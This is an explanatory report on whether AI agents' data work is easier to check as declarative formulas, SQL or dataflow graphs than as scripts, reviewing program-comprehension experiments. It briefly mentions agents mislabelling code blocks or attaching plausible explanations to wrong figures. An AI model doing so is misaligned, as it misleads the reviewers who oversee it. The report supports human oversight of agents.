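# Should AI agents express their work in declarative forms that people can inspect?

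## What does it mean for an agent to express its work declaratively?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over several steps, for example by reading files, running code and querying a database. When asked a question about data, the agent can give a bare answer, which is a result without the computation that produced it. It can also add an imperative script or a declarative form. An imperative script is code that lists the steps to carry out in order, usually changing stored values as it goes. A declarative form states the desired result and leaves the order of execution to an engine such as a database system or a spreadsheet program. The main declarative forms are spreadsheet formulas, queries in SQL (the standard language for querying tables in a database) and dataflow graphs, in which nodes are operations and arrows are the data passing between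 them. The agent's artifact is whatever it hands over for inspection besides the answer.

The choice matters most to the reviewer, who must decide whether to accept the work. In April 2026, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* reported that spreadsheet agents had success rates of 44–70% on real-world benchmarks, and that users have to reconstruct an agent's logic from its outcomes.

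Three things are at stake for such users and their organisations. Error detection means noticing a mistake before anyone relies on the result. Silent errors, which raise no warning and produce a plausible figure, are the hard case. Auditability is how far a third party can later establish what the agent computed, from which data, and whether it was right. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that is too difficult or too extensive for them to check fully unaided. An artifact can help with one of these and not another. For example, a saved query may help an auditor next year even if nobody read it when the agent wrote it.

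### One question in five forms

Suppose a company keeps one table of orders and another of refunds.

| Order | Region | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 100 |
| 2 | North | 200 |
| 3 | South | 300 |

| Refund on order | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 |

A manager asks an agent for net sales by region, meaning the order amounts minus the refunds. North sold 300 and refunded 80, which leaves 220. South sold 300 and refunded nothing. The bare answer is therefore one line:

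```
North 220, South 300
```

A reader can only judge whether these figures look reasonable. An agent that forgot the refunds would have reported 300 for each region, which looks just as reasonable. To check the line, the reader has to redo the work from the tables.

An imperative script in Python, a general-purpose programming language, might look like this:

```python
orders = [(1, "North", 100), (2, "North", 200), (3, "South", 300)]
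refunds = [(2, 50), (2, 30)]

region_of = {}
net = {}
for order_id, region, amount in orders:
    region_of[order_id] = region
    net[region] = net.get(region, 0) + amount
for order_id, refund in refunds:
    region = region_of[order_id]
    net[region] = net[region] - refund
print(net)
```

The first two lines hold the data. Square brackets enclose a list, each pair of parentheses encloses one row, and quotation marks enclose text. `=` stores the value on its right under the name on its left. The braces `{}` create an empty lookup table. `region_of` will hold the region of each order, and `net` will hold the running total for each region. A line that begins with `for` goes through the rows of a list one at a time, names each part of the row, and runs the indented lines below it. Square brackets after a name look up an entry, so `net[region]` is the total for that region. `net.get(region,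 0)` fetches the same total, or 0 if there is none yet. The second loop finds the region of each refunded order and subtracts the refund. `print` displays the result.

A reader of this script can see every operation and could carry it out by hand, but the values are harder to follow. The total for North is 100, then 300, then 250, then 220, all under the same name, so the reader must remember which lines have already run. The script also fixes the order of the steps whether or not the order matters. The first loop has to finish before the second starts, because a refund row contains no region, but the refunds of 50 and 30 could be processed in either order.

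In a spreadsheet, the agent could add a column for the net amount of each order and then total that column by region:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order | Region | Amount | Net | Refunded order | Refund | Region | Net sales |
| 2 | 1 | North | 100 | 100 | 2 | 50 | North | 220 |
| 3 | 2 | North | 200 | 120 | 2 | 30 | South | 300 |
| 4 | 3 | South | 300 | 300 | | | | |

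Two formulas, which the agent copies down their columns, produce columns D and H:

```
D2:  =C2-SUMIFS($F$2:$F$3,$E$2:$E$3,A2)
H2:  =SUMIFS($D$2:$D$4,$B$2:$B$4,G2)
```

The equals sign opens a formula, a letter and a number name a cell, and a colon joins the first and last cells of a range. According to Microsoft's *SUMIFS function*, the function takes the range to add up, then a range to test, then the criterion for the test. The formula in D2 therefore adds the refunds in column F whose order number in column E equals the number in A2, and the minus sign subtracts that sum from the amount in C2. Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references* explains that an ordinary reference shifts when a user copies the formula, so `=B4*C4` in one row becomes `=B5*C5` in the next. A dollar sign prevents the shift, so the copy in D3 totals the refunds for order 2 from the same list.

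The spreadsheet shows the intermediate figure for each order, which the script and the bare answer leave out. A reader who knows about the two refunds can confirm the 120 beside order 2 at once. Each formula stays hidden behind its value until someone selects the cell. The spreadsheet does not show the order of calculation, because Excel works it out. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes three stages: the program builds a tree of which cells depend on which others, uses the tree to list the formulas in calculation order, and then calculates, revising the list if it meets a formula whose inputs are not ready. Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* notes that one workbook may have several valid orders. The reader also cannot tell from the formula whether its range is long enough. A third refund typed into row 4 would lie outside `$F$2:$F$3` and be left out of the total.

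The SQL version assumes that the two tables sit in a database under the names `orders` and `refunds`:

```sql
SELECT o.region,
       SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)) AS net_sales
FROM orders AS o
LEFT JOIN (
    SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
    FROM refunds
    GROUP BY order_id
) AS r
  ON r.order_id = o.order_id
GROUP BY o.region;
```

The inner query is in the parentheses after `LEFT JOIN`. `FROM` names the table to use, and `SELECT` lists the columns to return. `GROUP BY order_id` groups rows with the same order number, `SUM(amount)` adds up the amounts in each group, and `AS refunded` names the sum. The result is a table with one row, which shows 80 refunded for order 2. The outer query calls this table `r` and the orders table `o`. A dot picks out a column, so `o.region` is the region column of the orders table. `LEFT JOIN` matches each order with the row of `r`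 that satisfies the condition after `ON`, and keeps the orders that have no match. Those orders have an empty value for `refunded`, which `COALESCE` replaces with 0. The outer `SUM` and `GROUP BY` then total the net amounts by region, and the semicolon ends the query.

Someone who reads SQL can find the agent's whole definition of net sales in one expression. They can also see that the query totals each order's refunds before joining them to the orders; joining first would give a wrong figure for North. But small words can change the result a lot. Without `LEFT`, for example, orders 1 and 3 would be missing. The query also doesn't include the data, so a reader can't see the 80 and the 120 in it or tell whether the tables are complete.

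The same computation as a dataflow graph:

```
refunds --> (total refunds per order) --+


|


v
orders ----> (attach refund total to each order, 0 if none)


|


v
                       (amount minus refund total)


|


v
                            (total per region) --> net sales
```

Plain words are tables, parentheses enclose operations, and each arrow carries the output of one operation to the next. A reader can quickly see that the answer draws on both tables and where they are combined, and could also see if the refunds branch were missing. But the labels only summarize the operations. To check the exact rule for matching an order to its refunds, the reader has to open the node rather than trust its label.

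### A scale from "how" to "what"

The query still contains some order, because its outer part needs the table that its inner part produces. Computer scientists ran into this difficulty long before AI agents. *An Overview of Nonprocedural Languages* (Leavenworth and Sammet, 1974) listed sixteen terms then in use, including "declarative", for languages that seemed "higher" than ordinary ones. The terms shared the idea that a user indicates what to achieve and leaves the method to the machine.

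Leavenworth and Sammet concluded that no language is nonprocedural in an absolute sense. They called the concept an "ever-moving target" and preferred the phrase "less procedural" because it explicitly compares two languages. For example, the expression `A = (B + C) * D + E * F` takes eight lines in assembly language, where each line is one machine operation. Before FORTRAN, an early high-level language, no program could translate the expression into those lines, so one could regard it as a statement of "what" to compute. Once FORTRAN could translate it, it was ordinary code. Their most extreme example is an English request to calculate the square roots of the primes from 3 to 95 and print them in two columns, which no translating system could handle in 1974. Language models now routinely turn such requests into working programs.

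If the meaning of "declarative" changes with the technology, a reviewer needs a more stable test. One is to check for arbitrary sequencing, which Leavenworth and Sammet's survey defines as any sequencing that the data dependencies of the problem do not dictate. In the sales example, the problem requires any method to read a refund before subtracting it, and every artifact above follows that order. The order in which the Python script visits the rows is arbitrary, and the formulas and the query leave it out. They can do so because of two features that the survey also lists: they select data by a property, such as a matching order number, and they apply one operation to a whole set, such as a sum over a group. Leavenworth and Sammet treat the pure dataflow language as the extreme case, with the minimum of sequencing, since each module waits only for the values it needs.

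The test applies to Python as well. The survey describes "single assignment" programs, in which at most one statement assigns values to each variable. The order of the statements doesn't matter in these programs, because a machine can work out the right sequence from the dependencies. The script above fails this condition because several lines write to `net`. A script that gave each intermediate table its own name and never altered it would pass, and would be much closer to the query than to the loops.

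A goal can be clear and still be impossible for a machine to carry out. The survey borrows the example of a request to find whole numbers that would refute Fermat's last theorem, which takes one line to write but which no engine could ever satisfy. Declarative forms work for tables because database and spreadsheet engines can already filter, match and add.

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on proving programs correct, applied the same scale to AI-written software in the 2026 essay *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*. The essay places programs and specifications on one spectrum. A specification states precisely what a program must do, so the program can be checked against it. According to Chlipala, a specification describes the desired behavior without saying how to achieve it, and often leaves the implementer some freedom, such as returning answers in any order. The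 query for net sales does both. It is close to the shortest exact description of a correct answer, and it leaves the engine free to list South before North. It is also a program, because a database can run it as it stands. SQL moves back towards "how" when specialists rework a query for speed or request an index, an extra data structure that makes lookups faster.

Programmers' habits already reflect this double role. They keep their SQL queries in version control, which records changes to code, but not the query plans, the detailed steps that a database engine generates from each query. Chlipala would extend this pattern to most software, with a machine-checked proof that the generated code meets its specification. He also argues that specifications can be much simpler to audit because they omit the details of optimisation. This is an engineer's judgment, not a result from testing readers,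 and it applies most strongly to large, heavily tuned programs, since a short program like the Python loop for three orders has no optimisation to omit.

Chlipala's requirement that a specification be unambiguous also rules out an agent's explanations in English. No engine computes the answer from a sentence like "I subtracted refunds from sales and totalled them by region", though it may look declarative because it describes a result without listing every step. An agent could attach that sentence to a wrong figure as easily as to a right one.

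The language an artifact is written in doesn't reliably show how declarative it is. In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model write logical constraints and passed them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints together. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, the solver finds x = 2 and y = 1 without being given the algebraic steps. The constraints were declarative, but the model wrote them in Python syntax because Python was closer to its training data. Conversely, models in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) tended to write imperative-style code even when asked for Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules. Including an example of declarative code in the prompt improved their results in almost every setting.

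That tendency plausibly comes from training data. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) notes that models train mostly on imperative code, and reports that a set of design guidelines, which an expert writes once, is enough to steer a coding agent towards declarative scripts for robots. The agent also produces Python modules, so its output is only partly declarative.

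A declarative query can also depend on procedural code. In *Declarative Techniques for NL Queries over Heterogeneous Data*, Khabiri, Kephart and colleagues (2025) use SQL to express what a user wants and leave the planning to a database engine, even when some of the data come from outside services. In one test, they replaced database tables, such as a table of museums, with services written in Python. The model writes its query as if `museum` were still a table, and a separate program swaps in a function that calls the service. A reviewer can see from the model's query what result it asks for, but the filtering and adding for that table happen in Python code that the query does not contain.

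### The output is not the prompt

Much recent writing uses "declarative" to describe what goes into a model. Some programmers use it when they advise giving an agent success criteria and letting it work out the steps. *Structured Prompt Language* (2026) proposes a language modelled on SQL for assembling prompts. Microsoft calls some customised versions of its Copilot assistant "declarative agents" because customers set them up by providing instructions, actions and knowledge. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) compared a "declarative" customer-service agent, which reads plain-language files on how to do its job, with an "imperative" one, which follows a fixed sequence of phases in code. Averaged over all conditions, neither arrangement improved task success. The experiment measured success, compliance and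 cost, so it doesn't show whether a person could check the work afterwards.

Whether a request is declarative doesn't determine whether the agent's work is. The manager's request for net sales by region is declarative, since it specifies a goal and no steps, and all five forms above answer it. An agent given step-by-step instructions could also deliver a query.

*SatLM* is the case most likely to cause confusion. Ye and colleagues call their method "declarative prompting" because the prompt contains worked examples of specifications, but the model's output is also a specification. On arithmetic word problems that involve systems of equations, the model answered 69.4% correctly with this method, against 43.4% when it wrote an imperative program. On the wider set from which those problems came, there was no gain (71.8% against 72.7%). These figures measure the accuracy of a 2023 model, and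 the tests did not require readers to find mistakes.

According to the same work, a solver guarantees that the answer follows from the specification. The answer is therefore right if the model translated the question correctly, which a person still has to check. Leavenworth and Sammet had already doubted that there would ever be an accurate way to ensure that people state precisely what they want. With an agent, the manager's request may not match what the manager wants, and the query may not match the request. If the manager had meant to deduct only refunds already paid out, the SQL above would be wrong, although the database would run it correctly. A reader couldn't detect the misunderstanding from the number 220 alone, but could notice in the query that no condition on payment appears after `FROM refunds`.

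## Do people understand declarative code better than loops and scripts?

A reviewer has to work out what a query does before they can notice that it lacks a condition. Researchers call this comprehension, and usually measure it by how quickly and correctly people can say what a piece of code does. In experiments on declarative code, people have mostly understood small specialised languages better than equivalent code in general-purpose languages, but declarative constructs inside Java and Python have helped readers in some experiments and slowed them down in others.

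Some programmers assumed the benefit before anyone tested it. *Understanding the Impact of Introducing Lambda Expressions in Java Programs* (Lucas et al., 2020) mentions a tool that rewrites older Java code with lambda expressions, short functions without a name. The tool's developers claimed that this makes code easier to understand, but presented no evidence.

The strength of a result depends on what the experimenters measured. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior software engineers rank eight short Java methods by difficulty over three rounds, with anonymous summaries of the group's answers between rounds. Then 44 students worked on the same methods. The time students needed to predict a method's output had a correlation of 0.86 with the engineers' ranking (1 would be perfect agreement). Students' ratings of how hard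 each method was correlated less, at 0.50. Questions about the text of the code, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition, gave weak negative correlations. Eight methods is a small sample, but the result is a reason to trust experiments in which people work out what code does more than those that ask which version looks clearer.

### Pipelines and self-updating formulas

The experiment closest to an agent's data work comes from Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle (2025), in *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small language built for one kind of task. Theirs is called Jayvee, and people use it to write data pipelines, which fetch data, clean it and store it. A Jayvee program begins with an overview of named blocks joined by arrows, for example:

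```
CarDataCSVExtractor
  -> CarDataInterpreter
  -> CarDataSQLiteLoader;
```

The program defines each block further down, so it is close to a dataflow graph written as text. The researchers compared it with a plain Python script that uses Pandas, a library for working with tables.

Fifty-seven master's students, mostly in data science and artificial intelligence, each read one pipeline in Jayvee and another in Python, in random order. They had to pick out the steps that the code contained from a list of possible steps beside it, such as "Download a file from the internet", and put them in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had no mistakes.

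| | Right with Python | Wrong with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Right with Jayvee | 17 | 24 |
| Wrong with Jayvee | 5 | 11 |

With Jayvee, 41 students got the pipeline right, compared with 22 with Python. Of the 29 who got only one pipeline right, 24 did so with Jayvee and 5 with Python, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Students took about four minutes with either language.

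A reviewer could easily make the same kinds of mistakes as these readers. In the first pipeline, 13 Python readers and two Jayvee readers missed a step that kept only some of the columns. The Pandas code selected the columns with a list of names in brackets, together with a command that set the data types. In the second pipeline, four Python readers and no Jayvee readers missed that the program downloads a file. Pandas uses the same command, `read_csv`, to open files from the same computer or from the internet, and only the address shows which, whereas Jayvee has a separate block for each. Seven Python readers and three Jayvee readers also said that the second program translated column names, which it did not do. A reviewer who thought a missing step was there would not notice that an agent had left it out.

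In a survey afterwards, students praised the overview, which let them skip details they did not need. They also liked that each block does one thing and that Jayvee forces every author to use this structure. One pointed out that a programmer could build similar blocks in Python but "hardly anybody will do this". Others disliked having to jump between the overview and the definitions. Some could not tell whether a block that turns existing columns into a new one keeps the old ones, because Jayvee hides that detail. An auditor might need it to check whether the output is right.

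Heltweg and colleagues largely designed Jayvee themselves, and they would welcome a replication by neutral researchers. But the students' greater familiarity with Python probably put Jayvee at a disadvantage. At the start of the semester, the students' median rating of their own experience was 4 out of 5 for Python and 1 for Jayvee. By the end, the course's median for Jayvee had risen only to 3.

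The result also agrees with earlier experiments by Kosar and colleagues, which Heltweg's team reviews. In 2010, Kosar's group compared XAML, a DSL for describing windows and buttons, with a library for the same task in C#, a general-purpose language. In 2012 they added DSLs for two other kinds of task, and in 2018 they ran a replication in which participants could use programming tools instead of paper. Each time, participants answered comprehension questions more accurately and efficiently with the DSL. The tools improved accuracy by about the same amount with both kinds of language. Most of these experiments used students, but Johanson and Hasselbring (2017) tested ecologists with moderate programming experience, who answered faster and more accurately with a DSL for ecosystem simulations than with the general-purpose language C++.

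In *On the Positive Effect of Reactive Programming on Software Comprehension*, Salvaneschi, Proksch and colleagues (2017) tested reactive programming, which works much like a spreadsheet. A single line can define `c` as `a + b`, and the system recomputes `c` whenever `a` or `b` changes. The usual alternative is the Observer pattern, in which the programmer attaches one piece of code to `a` and another to `b`, and each recalculates `c` when its variable changes. The same sum appears three times in the program, and a reader who looks only at the first one can't tell that `c` will keep changing.

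The researchers randomly assigned 127 computer science students to read ten short programs in either the reactive or the Observer style. Each program came with a multiple-choice question about its behaviour, such as how two squares move across the screen. The reactive group answered an average of 8.13 of the ten questions correctly, and the Observer group 7.05. The reactive group was significantly more accurate on four programs and faster on six. On the third program, 76% of the reactive group answered correctly, compared with 51% of the Observer group.

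The Observer group scored higher on only one program (75% against 65%, a difference that chance could explain). The reactive version of that program used a function called `switchOnce`, which some students may not have known, while the Observer version needed no special function. A general weakness of compact declarative code is that readers who don't know what an operation does have few smaller steps from which to work it out.

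Salvaneschi and colleagues also conclude that reactive code demands less skill. Stronger programmers scored higher in the Observer group (a correlation of 0.38), whereas in the reactive group the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because with about sixty students per group, chance could easily produce a gap this large between two correlations. The main result is better supported, since a first round with 38 students had already shown a difference in the same direction before the researchers added another 89.

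### Loops, streams and comprehensions

An agent that writes Python or Java can also choose a more declarative style within the language. In Python, a loop that adds up all order amounts above 100 takes four lines:

```python
total = 0
for amount in amounts:
    if amount > 100:
        total = total + amount
```

A list comprehension selects the amounts in a single expression, which `sum` then adds up:

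```python
total = sum([amount for amount in amounts if amount > 100])
```

Java has streams, which send a collection through a chain of operations:

```java
int total = Arrays.stream(amounts).filter(a -> a > 100).sum();
```

The part `a -> a > 100` is a lambda that tests whether a value is greater than 100, and `filter` keeps the values that pass. For order amounts of 100, 200 and 300, all three versions give 500.

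*Imperative versus Declarative Collection Processing* (Mehlhorn and Hanenberg, 2022) tested how well 20 people could work out the results of collection operations in Java, written either as loops or as declarative streams. Participants took 78% longer to read the loops, and they made significantly fewer errors with the streams.

Four years later, an experiment with Python comprehensions gave the opposite result. Da Costa, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, had 32 undergraduates predict the output of programs of four to eight lines while a camera tracked their eyes. In two tasks, which were to count the zeros and the even numbers in a list, some students saw a loop and others a comprehension. The median time was 55% longer with the comprehension (p = 0.01). Students reading the comprehension kept going back to its one dense line, while those reading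 the loop moved from line to line.

Both teams asked people to work out results, the task that Arvan and colleagues found most reliable, so the choice of task doesn't explain the conflict. The order of reading might explain it, because a stream lists its operations in the order they are applied to the data, while a comprehension puts the result first, then the source of the data, then the condition. Another possible reason is that counting zeros needs only a very simple loop, which leaves a shorter form little room for improvement. These are guesses, since the two experiments differ in language, readers and programs.

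Complexity seems to matter, but researchers disagree about how. Hnatkowska and Krych (2023), in *Comparing the understandability of iteration mechanisms over Collections in Java*, tested 99 people of varying age and seniority. They recommend streams for selecting items, transforming them and combining the results, as in the example above, but advise against streams for more complex tasks.

Zid, Zampetti and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Pythonic Functional Constructs' Understandability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about comprehensions. They paid 209 developers to modify short Python programs, so the results reflect how well the developers write code as well as how well they understand it. Overall, developers made 47% of the changes correctly when the program used a comprehension and 54% when it used loops. The researchers also measured each program's complexity by counting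 its conditions and repetitions. In their statistical model, comprehensions are harder to modify than loops when simple and easier when complex. However, the finding about complex comprehensions rests on very few programs, because the published coefficients put the crossover at a complexity of about 4.2 and only two of the ten comprehensions were above it.

The pattern was reversed for lambdas, and developers coped better with ordinary functions as complexity increased. These differed from the lambdas mainly in having a name and a separate definition, so this finding is only weak evidence about declarative style.

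One well-known negative result concerns only writing code, not reading it. In *An Empirical Study on the Impact of C++ Lambdas and Programmer Experience*, Uesbeck, Stefik and colleagues (2016) asked students and professionals to write C++ programs with either lambdas or iterators, which are objects that step through a collection one item at a time. Students who used lambdas took longer to write correct programs and were less likely to finish. According to a thesis of the same title, the lambda group spent 56% of its time fixing compiler errors, compared with 44% for the iterator group. A compiler translates code for the machine and rejects invalid syntax, so an agent would normally find and fix these errors before a reviewer sees the code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reading. It also found that experience mattered a great deal, explaining 45.7% of the variation in completion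 time.

### How clear the code feels

A reviewer who finds a query clear may approve it quickly, so it matters whether people actually understand code that seems clear to them. In the experiment by Hnatkowska and Krych, participants rated streams and lambdas as the most understandable way to process a collection. Their answers supported this rating in only one case. In the two examples that people rated clearest, they answered less accurately about the streams version than about any other.

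The Python developers in the experiment by Zid and colleagues had the opposite preference. When they saw two equivalent programs side by side, only 6% found the lambda easier to understand than the ordinary function, and 26% preferred the comprehension to the loop. But in the lambda tasks, they modified the two versions about equally well, with 53% and 55% of changes correct. Developers who used lambdas often were more likely to find them clear, but not significantly more likely to modify them correctly.

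Students didn't notice Jayvee's advantage. The typical student rated both pipelines as easy, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, although nearly twice as many understood the Jayvee version correctly. But students' impressions matched the test scores in the reactive programming experiment, where 73% of those who answered a questionnaire agreed that reactive code was easier to understand.

The mismatch is common enough that researchers measure it. Feitelson's review of experimental methods, *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments*, describes a metric by Scalabrino and colleagues that rates how deceptive code is by the gap between perceived and actual comprehension. An organisation that wants to know which artifact its reviewers understand should therefore test them on what each artifact does, because asking which one they prefer could lead it to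 choose the wrong format.

### Is declarative style the cause?

Even where people clearly did better with the declarative version, it usually differed from the alternative in several ways. In the Jayvee experiment, the Python readers weren't following loops over individual rows, because Pandas commands already work on whole columns and tables. Jayvee also displayed the order of the steps at the top of the program, and students had to report that order as part of their task. The advantage may come more from a visible outline and separate steps than from leaving the method to an engine.

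Heltweg and colleagues acknowledge that functions or classes, which group related code under a name, could give a Python program a structure similar to Jayvee's and reduce the difference. They chose plain scripts because people commonly write small pipelines that way. A user could instead instruct an agent to write one named function per step and list the calls in order at the top. We don't know whether readers would do as well with that code as they did with Jayvee, but it would be easy to test.

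The size of the language is another possible cause. A DSL for pipelines has few commands, and they use the vocabulary of the task. Students complained that Python offers many ways to do the same thing, each with its own library and terms. But a small language can also be imperative. Heltweg's team mentions BigDataScript, a DSL for pipelines of biological data that keeps the style of a script. To separate the effect of size from the effect of declarative style, researchers would need to compare declarative and imperative versions in both a small language and a general-purpose one. Kosar's experiments can't separate these effects either, because they compared DSLs with general-purpose languages.

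Names may also account for part of the gains. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) describes an experiment in which two groups did four exercises in understanding and maintaining the same code. Labels that named the algorithms in the code improved comprehension. Jayvee requires a name for every block, so its programs contain more such hints than a plain script does. Salvaneschi and colleagues replaced names that would have given away the answer, such as `constantSpeedPosition`, with neutral ones, such as `position`, so their result is better evidence for the style itself.

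Helpful names are also a risk when an agent writes the code. The experimenters had every reason to label their blocks truthfully, but an agent can give the name `RemoveDuplicates` to a block that leaves some duplicates in. A reader who relies on the overview, as the students said they did, would miss this.

The effect of length is easier to assess. Feitelson notes that when one construct needs more code than another, an experimenter can't tell whether the construct or the amount of code made the difference, unless the longer version does better. Jayvee was the longer version and did better, so brevity can't explain its advantage. Brevity may explain some of the advantage of reactive programs, which tend to be shorter than their Observer equivalents; 70% of the students who filled in the questionnaire believed that the shorter code helped. But brevity can also hurt when it comes from packing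 several operations into one line, as the Python comprehensions show.

### From reading code to reviewing it

The participants in these experiments represent some reviewers better than others. Arvan and colleagues report that about 90% of comprehension studies between 2010 and 2019 included students. Professionals jump to the parts of the code that matter, whereas novices tend to read from top to bottom. Heltweg's team warns against applying the Jayvee results to professional programmers. But many people who receive an agent's analysis are not professional programmers, and the students in the Jayvee experiment may be a reasonable stand-in for an analyst or scientist who knows the data and a little Python. We can learn little from any of the experiments above about a manager who has never read code.

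The programs were also tiny compared with what an agent can produce in a few minutes. Feitelson points out that reading a short snippet is a different task from understanding a whole system. Short experiments also can't show how understanding builds up over days. Larger programs could make declarative code either easier or harder to understand relative to scripts. An overview should become more valuable as a program grows, because there is more detail to skip. But Jayvee needs much more text than Pandas, and Heltweg and colleagues expect that large pipelines would take longer to read in their language. None of these experiments tested SQL, which has a separate literature and is perhaps the declarative language an agent is most likely to use for data.

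A reviewer has to work out what a program does and compare that with what it should do. The largest gap in the research is that few studies test the comparison. Salvaneschi's team considered planting bugs for the students to fix, but rejected the idea because the results would then depend on how well each student could write code. Heltweg's team left the search for errors to future work. In a survey of comprehension research up to March 2026, Arvan and colleagues counted 37 studies in which people answered questions about code and 30 in which they determined a program's output, but only nine in which they had to find a bug and one in which they had to decide whether the code was correct.

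## When does step-by-step order help the reader?

In the experiments on data pipelines and reactive programs, people did better with the declarative version, but two other lines of research favor step-by-step order. People have written hard database queries better or faster when the language let them work in steps, and students have understood business process diagrams better when the diagrams showed the order of the work. The SQL experiments tested writing, which an agent does for the reviewer, so they are weaker evidence about reading than their large effects suggest.

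### Writing queries in steps

Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, found in two experiments that people who used the query language TABLET wrote difficult queries better than people who used SQL. TABLET is more procedural, meaning its users spell out more of the order of operations. The languages are otherwise similar. They work on the same kind of tables, use identical constructs for anything unrelated to procedurality, and have similar Halstead levels, a measure of how high-level a program is, based on counts of its symbols.

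The cause could still be a particular feature of SQL rather than its lack of steps. SQL users at the time joined two tables by listing both and adding a condition that matched their rows. In 1982, Welty and Stemple debated with Donald Chamberlin, one of SQL's designers, whether an explicit JOIN would fix the problem. Modern SQL has an explicit JOIN, which the query for net sales uses. Simple slips also played a part. In *Correcting User Errors in SQL*, Welty (1985) compared 39 people who used SQL unaided with 40 who received corrections for certain kinds of error. Correction improved performance by 26%.

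More than forty years after TABLET, Davulcu, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Possible Positive Effect of Imperative Constructs*, tested a version of SQL that only looks more procedural. Suppose someone wants to find the orders with more than 50 in refunds. In standard SQL, they can put one query inside another:

```sql
SELECT order_id
FROM (SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
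      FROM refunds
      GROUP BY order_id) AS refund_totals
WHERE refunded > 50;
```

They can also use a WITH clause, which names the inner query first:

```sql
WITH refund_totals AS (
      SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
      FROM refunds
      GROUP BY order_id)
SELECT order_id
FROM refund_totals
WHERE refunded > 50;
```

The researchers' extension makes the named query look like an assignment in Python or Java:

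```
refund_totals = (
      SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
      FROM refunds
      GROUP BY order_id);
SELECT order_id
FROM refund_totals
WHERE refunded > 50;
```

All three versions mean the same thing and return order 2. A program can turn the third version into the second just by adding `WITH`, replacing the equals sign with `AS` and deleting the semicolon after the parenthesis. The `WITH` clause only names subqueries. *VeriEQL* (2024), which describes a tool for checking whether two SQL queries are equivalent, defines the clause as evaluating each subquery, attaching its name to the result, and then evaluating the main query with those names available. This definition determines the answer, but an engine can use any method that produces it.

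Twenty-four students who had passed a database course each did one task in standard SQL and another with the extension. Half began with standard SQL. The first task was to find an insurer's unprofitable customers using three intermediate quantities, and the second was to choose racing drivers in a similar way. Students could search the internet, and they were timed until their query returned the right result or 80 minutes had passed. They took about 58 minutes on average with standard SQL and 30 with the extension. All but one were faster with the extension. The gap was just as wide in the first round alone, before anyone had tried both versions.

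The researchers had assumed that the students knew WITH, but none of them used it. The experiment therefore compares named steps with nested queries, and doesn't show that assignments are better than WITH clauses. Davulcu and colleagues suggest that the position of the name may matter. In the nested version, `refund_totals` comes after the closing parenthesis, so a reader has to find where the subquery begins and ends to see what the name refers to. In the other two versions, the name comes first.

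The experiment also bears on the debate with Chamberlin, because students had an explicit JOIN in both conditions and the named steps still cut their time by almost half. However, the instructions for both tasks described the calculation step by step, and the researchers expect a benefit only for problems of that kind. They also introduced the extension just before the experiment, which may have made students feel they ought to use it.

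### How much does a writing experiment say about reading?

Davulcu and colleagues considered testing reading instead, but decided against it partly because it is hard to define when someone has understood a query, and partly because they expected a small effect. They thought named steps help most when people rewrite a query or replace parts of it. The 52% is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a reviewer would read.

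The students lost some of their time to problems that someone reviewing an agent's work wouldn't face. Half of them visibly struggled with subqueries, for example with naming them or deciding what belonged after `FROM` and what after `WHERE`. Davulcu's team also cites an analysis by Ahadi and colleagues of more than 160,000 snapshots of students' SQL queries, in which about 54% of the faulty queries contained syntax errors. An agent would normally fix syntax errors before a review, just as it would fix compiler errors.

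But writing a query involves a lot of reading. *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages* (Fahland, Lübke and colleagues, 2009) draws on research showing that programmers do not write from top to bottom, but move between parts of the problem and keep rereading what they have written. In the SQL experiment, the one student who ran out of time was using standard SQL. The student had lost a requirement while writing the query and couldn't work out that it was missing. This is a single case, but it is the closest the experiment came to testing error detection. Someone reviewing an agent's nested query also has to notice what is missing, but without the advantage of having written the query.

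### Different notations for different questions

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists had two explanations of why some programming languages might be easier to understand than others. One was that some languages let readers move information from the page into working memory more quickly. The other was that readers translate every language into the same mental form, and some languages are already closer to that form. Fahland and colleagues point out that both explanations imply that one language can be easier than another for every purpose.

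*Comprehension and Recall of Miniature Programs* (Gilmore and Green, 1984) is based on a different idea, which psychologists call the match-mismatch account. On this account, the best notation depends on the question the reader has to answer, and is the one that requires the fewest mental operations to answer it. The account distinguishes sequential information, about how one thing leads to another ("after this action, what might happen next?"), from circumstantial information, about the conditions behind an outcome ("what combination of circumstances will cause this action?").

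Suppose an agent handles refund requests according to a fixed policy. An imperative version might be:

```
if region is North:
    if amount > 100: send to manager
    else: pay
else: pay
```

A declarative version of the same policy lists the conditions for each outcome:

```
send to manager when: region is North and amount > 100
pay when: region is not North, or amount is 100 or less
```

If a request for 80 arrives from North, a reader can follow the first version line by line and reach "pay". To see which requests go to a manager, a reader needs only one line of the second version, but in the first has to find the action and work backwards through the conditions around it. This is easy in either version when there are two conditions, but a reader would probably notice the difference with ten.

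According to Fahland and colleagues, experiments by Green and by Gilmore and Green supported the account. Procedural languages made sequential information easy to find but tended to obscure circumstantial information, and declarative languages did the reverse. If this is right, neither kind of code is easier to read in general.

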